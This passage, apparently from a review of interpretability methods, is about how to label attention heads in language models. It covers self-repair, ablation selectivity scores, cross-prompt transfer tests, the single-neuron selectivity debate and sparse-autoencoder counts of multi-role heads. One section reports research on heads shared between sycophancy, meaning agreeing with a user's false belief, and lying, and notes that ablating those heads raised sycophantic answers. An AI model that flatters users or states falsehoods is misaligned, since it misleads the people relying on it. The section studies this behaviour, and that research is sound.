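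The method also doesn't show what a facilitating head computes. Given an antonym prompt with ten examples, the model must both work out the task and produce the antonym, and the gates don't separate the two. Nam and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one form of a task and destroy it on another. They fitted gates on five word tasks to keep learning from examples and remove instruction following, then tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98 to 92 percent, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98 percent to zero. With the aims swapped, accuracy with instructions fell to 21 percent even though the gates were meant to preserve it, so the separation was only partial.

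Others have already put the three classes to use. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) builds a method for correcting overconfident errors on them.

### Self-repair and the backup name movers

After knocking out the three name movers, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that had taken over. They selected the eight that now had the largest direct influence on the answer and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two mostly copied "John".

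Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that backup heads also move names in ordinary text when the model is intact, although their name suggests that they act only after another head fails. The paper suggests that an earlier head normally moves the name and writes a signal that it has done so, which suppresses later heads with the same ability. If this account, which the paper calls speculative, is right, the two labels reflect the order of the layers more than a difference in function.

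They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with what happens when it is removed:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. An ablation study would report the head's importance as 0.2.

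Some of this compensation involves no other head. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

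Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

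Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, mostly in later layers. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They also observed informally that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. Single-head ablation may therefore understate the importance of heads that write answers more than that of heads that prepare information for them.

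Partial repair is often harmless when a researcher only wants to know whether a head matters, because the most important heads still stand out. It is more of a problem for borderline heads and for any score that compares sizes. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the size of the stream most.

### Quirke's stress test

Many papers assign a head a role because removing it damages a task, its output contains information about the task, and putting its output back repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether such a head also holds the computation in a form that works in another prompt. Three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each answered 25 prompts from each of five computation families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties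 of digits, ordering dates, and adding or subtracting clock times. A sixth family, of factual questions, served as a control.

**Necessity.** Quirke set each head's output to zero at every token and recorded the damage $\Delta_f(h)$, which is the drop in the right answer's log-probability on family $f$. The selectivity of head $h$ for a target family is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

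The formula subtracts the largest damage to any other family, not the average, so harm to just one other family lowers the score. The score only covers the families tested, so a head that is also needed for translation could still look selective if translation is not among them.

Quirke then ablated the five top-ranked heads for each of the 18 combinations of model and family, which the paper calls cells. The effect was cleanly selective in 13 cells, selective with broader damage in two, and not selective in three. Five cells show how these verdicts relate to the numbers.

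| Cell | Damage to target | Largest damage elsewhere | Selectivity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | clean |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 | clean |
| Mistral, digits | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | broad |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | not selective |

Removing Llama's date heads does three times as much damage elsewhere as removing Mistral's digit heads, yet only the digit heads count as broad. No single cutoff reproduces all the labels, whether it is set on the damage elsewhere or on the difference or ratio between that and the damage to the heads' own family, so the count of 13 rests partly on judgement. Mistral's arithmetic cell clearly fails, because removing those heads hurt another family as much as it hurt arithmetic.

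**Decodability.** Quirke trained simple classifiers to identify the prompt family from the combined outputs of the five heads, and they were right 76 to 93 percent of the time. Finer distinctions could sometimes be read from one head. The property in question, such as odd or prime, could be read from the leading head for Llama's digit prompts with 92 percent accuracy. The specific comparison could be read from the leading head for Mistral's comparison prompts only 4 percent of the time, although the family could be read from the five heads with 91 percent accuracy. Quirke counts that head as decodable, but a classifier can recognise comparison prompts without distinguishing between the comparisons.

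Quirke used same-prompt repair to test where a head's contribution matters. After zeroing the head, he restored its original output at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens, since restoring it at both would just undo the ablation. The test can't show what the head contributes. The leading arithmetic head in Qwen works almost entirely at the answer tokens, where restoring its output repaired all the damage, compared with 2 percent at the prompt tokens. Other heads work while the model is still processing the question.

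**Cross-prompt transfer.** For the last test, Quirke copied a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation. If the head holds the operation, the model should apply the source's operation in the target. Quirke required the copied output to change which answer ranked first and to have a larger effect than in several controls, including one where the source and target share the same operation and one where they share the same answer.

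### Time arithmetic in Qwen

The heads for clock times in Qwen looked like the best candidates. Removing the five selected heads did 1.875 nats of damage on time prompts and at most 0.486 nats on any other family. The leading head, head 0 in the first layer, matters while the model processes the question. Restoring its output at prompt tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage, compared with 6 percent at answer tokens.

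Quirke copied the head's output from addition prompts into subtraction prompts. For example, the source prompt might ask what time it is three hours after five o'clock, and the target prompt might ask for the time three hours before. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. Without a control, the increase would look like evidence that the head carries addition.

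Copying raised the score of the source's answer by 1.338 nats even when the source and target had the same operation. This was 0.129 nats more than when their operations differed. The scores of other candidates also changed, including those of impossible times. Quirke concludes that the patch transferred general content of the source prompt, such as its numbers and format.

None of the heads or head sets in Quirke's main comparison transferred an operation. Eight of them were suitable for the test because they acted at the prompt. In five of these cases, the patch had almost no effect or lowered the score of the source's answer. In the other three, including the Qwen case, the controls had about as much effect as the patch.

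### How far the negative result goes

Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, covering every model and every family. The transfer results also lack complete confidence intervals and corrections for multiple tests, so the difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. It is safer to conclude only that the effect of changing the operation did not exceed the control, which still undermines the claim of a time-addition head. The fixed templates and the 25 items per family limit how far any of the results generalise.

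A negative result also means little if the test can't detect a positive one. Quirke ran two positive controls. One added a function vector, the kind of task summary that Todd and colleagues extracted, to Qwen prompts that didn't specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27 to 80 percent. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, the same vector never succeeded. The head transfers are like this harder case, because the target prompt already specifies an operation.

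For the other control, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, using three random seeds. In one of the three resulting models, a compact signal for the operation formed in the residual stream. Adding this signal to a prompt overrode the requested operation 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random direction of the same size. An override is therefore possible in a toy model through the residual stream. Neither control shows that copying one head's output in a 7-billion-parameter model would reveal an operation stored in that head. The operation might also be spread over many heads or held in other components.

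How much a failed transfer matters depends on the label. A head can be essential to time arithmetic because it passes on the hours, and such a head would fail this test but still be essential. Failing is evidence against the stronger claim that the head selects the operation.

### The wording each kind of evidence supports

For head 0 in Qwen's first layer, the evidence supports a label such as "contributes to time prompts while the model reads the question". Calling it a "time-addition head" would require a successful transfer. Labels based on the other methods should likewise claim only what the tests show. An ablation that does little damage doesn't support any label, because self-repair may be hiding the head's contribution.

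| Evidence | Claim it licenses |
|---|---|
| Copy score or MAPS score | The head's weights would promote this token if it attended to that one |
| Direct contribution to the logits | On these prompts, the head's own output favours or opposes this answer |
| Selective damage from ablation | The model relies on the head for this family more than for the other families tested |
| High facilitation in a gating fit | The head belongs to one set of heads that can perform the task |
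| Decodability | Information about the task is present in the head's output |
| Same-prompt repair | The head's contribution matters at these tokens |
| Transfer that exceeds matched controls | The head's output can carry the operation into another prompt |

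## Turning scores on several roles into a verdict of selective or entangled

Scoring a set of heads on several roles produces a table with a row for each head and a column for each role. A head's verdict, selective or entangled, is calculated from its row. The scores can be attention ratios, output sizes or ablation damages, and the verdict applies only to the measure used. Researchers can summarise a row in several reasonable ways, and these can give different verdicts for the same head.

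This example uses three invented heads and three roles. Each entry is an ablation damage, the drop in the right answer's log-probability (in nats) when the head is removed.

| Head | Adding clock times | Ordering dates | Recalling capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

### Four summaries of a row

The margin is the largest damage in the row minus the second largest:

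$$\text{margin} = d_{(1)} - d_{(2)}$$

For head A, the margin is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Quirke's selectivity score equals this margin whenever the target family is harmed most.

The deviation score compares a head's result on one role with the head's own average over all the roles. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, used it to merge several fine-tuned copies of a model into one. For each task, they wanted to keep the changes that fine-tuning had made to the relevant heads and undo the rest. Choosing the heads that write the largest vectors would have favoured heads that are active on every task, so they used

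$$S_{h,t} = \frac{a_{h,t} - \mu_h}{\mu_h + \epsilon}$$

where $a_{h,t}$ is the average size of head $h$'s output on task $t$, $\mu_h$ is the mean of those sizes over all the tasks, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With damages in place of output sizes, head A scores (0.90 − 0.333) / 0.333 = 1.70 for adding times.

The effective number of roles starts by turning the damages into shares, $p_r = d_r / \sum_s d_s$, and then computes

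$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_r p_r^2}$$

A head has $N = 1$ if all its damage falls on one role, and $N = 3$ if its damage is split equally among three. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the effective number of species in a habitat.

The simplest summary is the number of roles on which the damage reaches a cutoff, here 0.10 nats. Pande and colleagues counted roles this way, but with attention ratios, when they let one head have several.

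| Head | Margin | Deviation score, top role | Effective number of roles | Roles at 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1.70 | 1.23 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.90 | 3 |
| C | 0.04 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

### Why head C looks the most selective

A has by far the largest margin, and B and C have nearly equal ones, although B affects all three roles and C barely affects any. A small margin can therefore mean either that a head has several roles or that it does very little.

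The deviation score and the effective number both rank C as the most selective head, with the best possible value on each, even though removing C does only 0.04 nats of damage. Both measures depend only on the shares, apart from the tiny $\epsilon$, so multiplying every damage in C's row by 20 would leave them unchanged. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.03 nats, A would have three roles and C one, while with a cutoff of 0.30 nats, B would have two.

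The same disagreement occurs with real heads. In Llama, the margin of Quirke's five date heads was three times that of the five arithmetic heads. But the date heads did up to 60 percent as much damage elsewhere as on their own family, compared with only 3 percent for the arithmetic heads.

One remedy is to check first that the head matters, by requiring its largest damage to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.10 nats, C gets no verdict, and the shares separate A from B. A larger $\epsilon$ in the deviation score has a similar effect. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, A scores 1.48, C 0.42 and B 0.17.

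Such a floor will sometimes exclude a head that matters, because backup heads can hide the damage. For this reason, Tan and colleagues consider the ranking of individual heads noisy. They pool the heads that several versions of their test select and rely on that group more than on exact ranks.

### Adding a fourth role

Suppose the researcher now also tests subtracting clock times, and removing head A costs 0.85 nats there. Its row becomes (0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85).

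| Summary of head A | Three roles | Four roles |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Deviation score, top role | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| Effective number of roles | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Roles at 0.10 or more | 1 | 2 |

A's weights and its effect on every prompt in the original test have not changed, but its margin is now as small as B's was. The verdict changed because selectivity depends on which roles are tested.

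The new verdict is better if A contributes something different to each of the two clock roles, adding and subtracting, because the researcher has then found a second role that the smaller table left out. But if A passes the hours on to later heads, it has one function that both tests depend on, and it only looks entangled because the table counts that function twice.

We can't distinguish these cases from A's row alone, but comparing the columns can help. If the damages on adding and subtracting are nearly equal for every head in the model, the two tests measure much the same thing, and it makes sense to merge them. Averaging the two columns gives A the row (0.875, 0.05, 0.05) and a margin of 0.825. If some heads matter for adding but not for subtracting, the roles are separable, and A's high damage on both is better evidence of entanglement.

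Every study makes this choice when it defines what counts as one role. Quirke's time family combines adding and subtracting clock times, so the large margin of the time heads in Qwen depends partly on that grouping. If each operation had its own column, the same heads could have a margin close to zero. Quirke treats the families as tools for the experiment and doesn't assume that they match how the model divides its abilities.

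Adding roles that have nothing to do with the head can also change the result. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the deviation score for a head's top role is

$$S = R\,p_1 - 1$$

where $R$ is the number of roles and $p_1$ the top role's share. If the researcher adds six roles on which A has no effect to the original three, $R$ rises from 3 to 9 and A's score from 1.70 to 7.10. The other three summaries don't move. Deviation scores from studies with different numbers of roles are therefore not comparable.

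Li and colleagues note that their score is relative to the tasks being merged. A head that writes equally large vectors on coding and maths, and nothing on safety or instruction following, would score 1 for both coding and maths when all four tasks are included, but 0 for both when only coding and maths are. That is reasonable for merging, where the aim is to find which of the included tasks a head favours, but it would be a strange basis for a lasting label.

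Li and colleagues applied the score to these four tasks in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and took the top 20 percent of heads for each task. Many pairs of tasks shared few of these heads. Coding and maths overlapped moderately, which they attribute to the structured reasoning both require. But part of the low overlap comes from the formula. A head's deviations from its own mean add up to zero across the tasks, so a high score on one task forces lower scores on others. The score is also based on output size, so a high score shows that a head's output is larger than usual on a task, but not that the task depends on that head.

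### Units and signs

Comparing damages across columns assumes that a nat means the same thing in each. Suppose the model's advantage over guessing is 4.0 nats on adding times, 3.5 on ordering dates and only 0.5 on recalling capitals. Removing head B then eliminates 10 percent of that advantage on times, 10 percent on dates and 50 percent on capitals. B was entangled and mattered least for capitals when damage was measured in nats, but it matters most for capitals when damage is measured in percentages, and the effective number of roles falls from 2.90 to 1.81. Nats are the better unit for measuring how far the head shifts the predictions, and percentages are better for measuring how much of an ability depends on the head.

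Damages can also be negative, because removing a head sometimes improves the model's answers. A head D with damages (0.50, −0.40, 0.05) has a margin of 0.45 and one role above 0.10, and neither summary shows that it considerably harms ordering dates. The other two summaries give values that would be impossible if all three damages were non-negative. The deviation score is 9.0, when it could be at most 2, and the effective number of roles is 0.05, when it would be at least 1. Li and colleagues avoid negative scores by using the size of a vector, which is never negative.

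Taking absolute values brings D's effective number to a sensible 2.19, but hides the fact that the head helps with one role and hinders another. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) drops the sign at an earlier stage. Its importance score for head $h$ on one task is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

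where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the model's error on an example) and $\xi_h$ is a switch that multiplies the head's output. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if the head's output were slightly stronger or weaker. Since the score takes the absolute value for each example before averaging, a head that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half scores the same as one that helps equally on all of them. A table built from such scores can show which tasks are sensitive to a head, but not which ones it serves. It is safer to keep the signs and summarise helpful and harmful effects separately, much as Nam and colleagues do with their facilitating and interfering classes.

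### The precedent from single neurons

Head C's selectivity does not match its importance. The same distinction caused a dispute about image classifiers in 2018, a year before Voita and colleagues labelled heads in translation models. Many researchers had described single neurons that responded to one kind of image, and had often presented them as explaining how the network worked.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such neurons. They borrowed an index from neuroscience:

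$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's highest average activity on any one class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that is equally active on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one. For the damages of heads A, B and C, the index is 0.89, 0.14 and 1.00, so it also ranks C first.

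They then removed the units one at a time and measured the harm to the network. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on a much larger set of photographs, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. A measure that also counts information units carry about many classes gave similar results.

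Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it harms overall accuracy, but found that it does predict harm to particular classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one class in 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

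The two findings are compatible because the two groups summarised importance differently. Morcos and colleagues used something like the average of a row, and Zhou and colleagues also looked at its largest entry. If head A had no effect on 362 further roles, removing it would do about 0.003 nats of damage on average but still 0.90 nats on adding times. Head C is unimportant by either summary. The largest of 365 entries is also the one most likely to be inflated by chance, so it needs more careful checking than an average does.

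Ablation can't establish whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network that has already learned to use it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. In one network, a penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. In another, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 didn't affect accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried.

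The penalty could in principle shift selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell. They also considered units that are silent on most images and weakly active on the rest, which would score very high on the index, much as head C does. Such units didn't explain the loss of accuracy, because most units were still active on at least 80 percent of images after accuracy had dropped.

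Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. Their evidence comes only from image classifiers and covers only selectivity for whole classes. A unit that detects curved edges might be useful for many classes and so score low on their index. The importance of selective units also seems to depend on the stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they are important for learning in the first passes through the training data.

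*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several selectivity measures on the same units of one image network. The measures gave different estimates, which, according to the paper, explains some of the conflicting conclusions about whether selective units matter. None of these results settles how selective a language model's attention heads are or how much the model depends on them, but they are good reason to measure importance separately from selectivity.

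### What to report with the verdict

Readers need a head's scores on each role to check its verdict. A report should name every role it tested, including those on which the head scored near zero, and explain which prompts it grouped into each role. It should give the effect size for each role, with its sign, unit and sampling error, followed by the summary and cutoff used to reach the verdict. Xu states a cutoff for its highest-class labels but leaves out the second-highest class.

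For head A, a complete statement could be: "Removing this head does 0.90 nats of damage on adding clock times, 0.05 on ordering dates and 0.05 on recalling capitals. Among these three roles, it is selective for adding clock times, with a margin of 0.85 against a cutoff of 0.50." Anyone who later tests the head on subtracting clock times can enter the new damage in the row and recalculate the margin.

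## How many heads serve one role and how many serve several

Pande and colleagues used attention patterns to count the roles of every head in BERT. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar count for GPT-2 small using the heads' outputs, and estimated that about 90 percent of its 144 heads do at least two unrelated things. Other researchers have described heads that do one recognisable thing in very different texts. These findings can both be right, because a researcher who defines roles more broadly will count fewer of them per head.

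### Heads that do one thing in varied text

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is a well-known candidate for a selective head. It is one of the two heads that lower the probability of the correct name on the indirect-object prompt. Callum McDougall and colleagues gave it a broader label, copy suppression, which means lowering the probability of a token that has already appeared in the text. Kissane and colleagues found the same behaviour when they broke the layer's output into separate components. Some of these components lowered the logit of a token from earlier in the text, and this head contributed most to them. This supports the label but doesn't rule out other roles.

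A role can also apply to many different inputs. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of objects and asked it to find the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers attended from the end of the prompt to the one fruit in the list. The researchers copied such a head's query vector into a second prompt, which had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

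Changing one head's query often did not change the model's answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore fitted an on-off switch for every head, using 1,024 examples, to find a small set whose queries they could copy together. They chose the heads using only object categories, then tested them on other criteria. The score is the share of prompts in which the model picked the item that fitted the copied criterion.

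| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The copied queries also worked when the second prompt was in another language or had a different list format, but they worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seems to rely more on marking the matching items as it reads them and less on searching for them at the end.

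These heads pass a transfer test, unlike any of the heads in Quirke's main comparison, although Sharma and colleagues copied queries rather than outputs. Their role is better described as "selecting items by meaning" than as a separate role for each criterion, because heads chosen for finding fruit could also find actors. The failure on rhymes shows the limit of that role. If each criterion did count as a role, the heads would be highly entangled. A successful transfer doesn't show what else the heads do.

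The compressed-sensing study of 2026 provides evidence for selectivity by switching off random groups of heads and inferring from the results which few heads a task depends on. For grade-school maths in Llama-3.1-8B, it found five. Such small sets make it less likely that every task depends on most of the heads, but a head in one task's set can still have other, untested roles.

### Counting the roles of all 144 heads

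Kissane and colleagues made their count with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a long fixed list. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a single meaning. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, on the short vectors of the layer's 12 heads joined end to end:

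$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $z$ is the joined vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is (usually zero), and $b$ is a constant. The output matrix has not yet mixed the heads at this point, so each direction can be cut into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

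$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If three slices have lengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features in which that head had the largest shares. Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the team, then looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged whether the ten features belonged together.

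| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90 percent estimate counts every head outside the first row as having several roles. Counting the eight heads in the second row as single-role lowers it to 85 percent.

The results were clear for some heads. All the top features of head 11 in layer 4 identified it as a previous-token head. Nine of the top ten features of head 5 in layer 0 were about duplicate tokens, which agrees with the label Yamagiwa and colleagues gave that head.

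The rule that all ten features must agree is strict, because some features have no clear meaning. Kissane and colleagues could interpret only about 80 percent of the features they sampled at random. If every head had one role, and each of its top ten features had a 20 percent chance of being uninterpretable and counting as an exception, all ten would agree in only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent, of heads. That is close to the 9.7 percent they found. But about 68 percent of heads would have at most two exceptions, and only 15 percent did. Uninterpretable features could explain why so few heads are in the first row, but probably not why so many are in the last.

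Kissane and colleagues also checked one head without using the autoencoder. The top features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested two unrelated behaviours: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address. They wrote prompts for each behaviour and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 2 did the most harm in both cases. This is good evidence that the head contributes to both behaviours, though the comparison covers only the 12 heads of one layer. The head might also be the most important in its layer for many other kinds of text, in which case its two effects could come from something more general.

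In a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an early-layer head whose behaviours are easier to tell apart. Their paper, *HeadVis*, describes Anthropic's tool of the same name for looking at heads over a wide range of text. Earlier work had studied this head as one of those that track the width of a line by counting characters since the last line break. To do this, it attends from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text it has two further behaviours. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokenizer splits "interpretability".

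These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. The head's query, key and output vectors also fell into three separate clusters when the researchers projected them onto the directions in which they varied most. They chose this head for its clarity, so it shows that entangled heads exist in a production model but doesn't help to estimate how common they are. Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim had already described a polysemantic head in a four-layer transformer in 2023.

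One head can serve unrelated roles without interference between them because its output can point in many directions. Later layers can read information about years from one direction and information about line width from another. A single neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers would need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish between its meanings.

### How the method can split one broad role

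Kissane and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound on the share of entangled heads, since a head whose top ten features all fit one role may have other roles among its lower-ranked features. But the estimate could also be too high if the features split one broad role into pieces that look unrelated.

An induction head, for example, can copy any token, and each token needs its own output direction. A feature in this kind of autoencoder has only one direction, so no single feature can represent induction. Kissane and colleagues instead found hundreds of narrow induction features, such as "'board' comes next by induction". Luger and colleagues criticise this whole family of methods for splitting roles like copying across many features when it might be better to treat those features as one.

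The annotator could group the induction features into one role because induction was already a familiar idea, but a broad role that nobody has named is harder to recognise from ten separate features. Head 10 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small is a borderline case. All ten of its top features respond to the topic of a passage and promote words related to it. The annotator marked the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say that it could plausibly count as a single-role "context" head. They don't report how many of the 118 mixed heads would change category under broader groupings.

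The ranking also doesn't account for how often a feature is active. A head could do the same thing in nearly all text and still have several rare, unrelated features among its top ten. Kissane and colleagues also measure how much each head adds to a feature's activation on a given prompt. Averaging this measure over ordinary text would show how much of a head's work each role accounts for.

### Heads shared between tasks

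A researcher can also look for entangled heads by ranking all the heads separately for two tasks and comparing the top of each list. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, did this for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, and for what the paper calls lying. A head's score is the size of the change in its average output between two kinds of prompt. For sycophancy, the prompts differ in whether the opinion the user states is correct, and for lying, they differ in whether a statement is true.

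Gemma-2-2B-IT has 208 heads, eight in each of 26 layers. Of its top 15 heads for sycophancy, 13 were also in the top 15 for lying. Two random sets of 15 would share $15 \times 15 / 208$ heads on average, or about one. The expected overlap is higher if both tasks depend on the same layers. For example, if both lists took five heads from each of the same three layers, they would share about nine by chance. To account for this, Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times, which preserves the number of top heads per layer. An overlap of 13 was still very unlikely to arise by chance ($p < 10^{-4}$).

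The overlap also depended on what the tasks had in common. It stayed at 13 when Pandey replaced the true and false statements with a factual question task that still involved judging correctness, and fell to 5 when the new task didn't involve judging correctness. The overlap with sentiment and topic tasks was four to seven times the chance level. Even unrelated tasks therefore share more heads than expected by chance on this measure, and only the overlap beyond what unrelated tasks share is specific to sycophancy and lying.

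It's less clear that the shared heads have two roles. Zeroing all 13 raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28 to 81 percent, but accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. The heads look entangled when scored by their outputs, but selective for resisting the user when scored by ablation. Pandey proposes that they carry one signal, "this statement is wrong", in both tasks. If so, they have one role that both tasks use, and the model must have another way to judge isolated facts when these heads are zeroed.

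Ranking the heads by activation patching gave less consistent results. The two lists shared 10 of 15 heads in Gemma and 11 of 15 in a small Qwen model, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. With the output score, the lists for that Llama model had shared 21 of 32 heads.

Pandey also ranked heads on a third task, prompts about contested opinions, where neither answer is false. In Gemma, four heads were in the top 15 for all three tasks, compared with about 0.08 expected by chance. But the direction associated with agreeing on opinions was almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and lying. This suggests that the shared heads write something different for opinions than for facts, so they more likely serve two roles across those tasks, though they may serve only one across sycophancy and lying.

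Comparing more tasks makes it easier to find heads that do something generic. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and school science questions. For each task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and every MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They kept the components that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of 1,000 examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components met this threshold on all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and only three were attention heads, out of the model's 672.

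Li and Subramani then ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where the three heads attended from the last position.

| Head | Attention to the first token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The head in layer 4 is an attention sink, and being on all six lists doesn't mean it has six roles. The head in layer 15, by contrast, reads the prompt's content and attends to whatever matters for the task. It gave 34 percent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 percent to the names in indirect-object sentences. Someone who tested it only on addition might call it a digit head. "Reads the relevant items" fits all the prompts better, though 16 prompts per task is a small sample and the attention pattern doesn't show what the head does with the items.

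Averaged over five models, removing the components on a task's own list lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those on another task's list. This is weaker evidence that heads are entangled than it appears, because MLP blocks account for most of the overlap between the lists, and the lists depend heavily on how importance is estimated. Li and Subramani used two estimation methods and measured the overlap between lists as the share of all listed components that appear on both. Under one method, the lists for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while the lists that the two methods produced for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

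### How finely to describe a role

So far, researchers have grouped cases into roles by judgement, but they can test some groupings by using the description of a role to predict what the head will do on new inputs.

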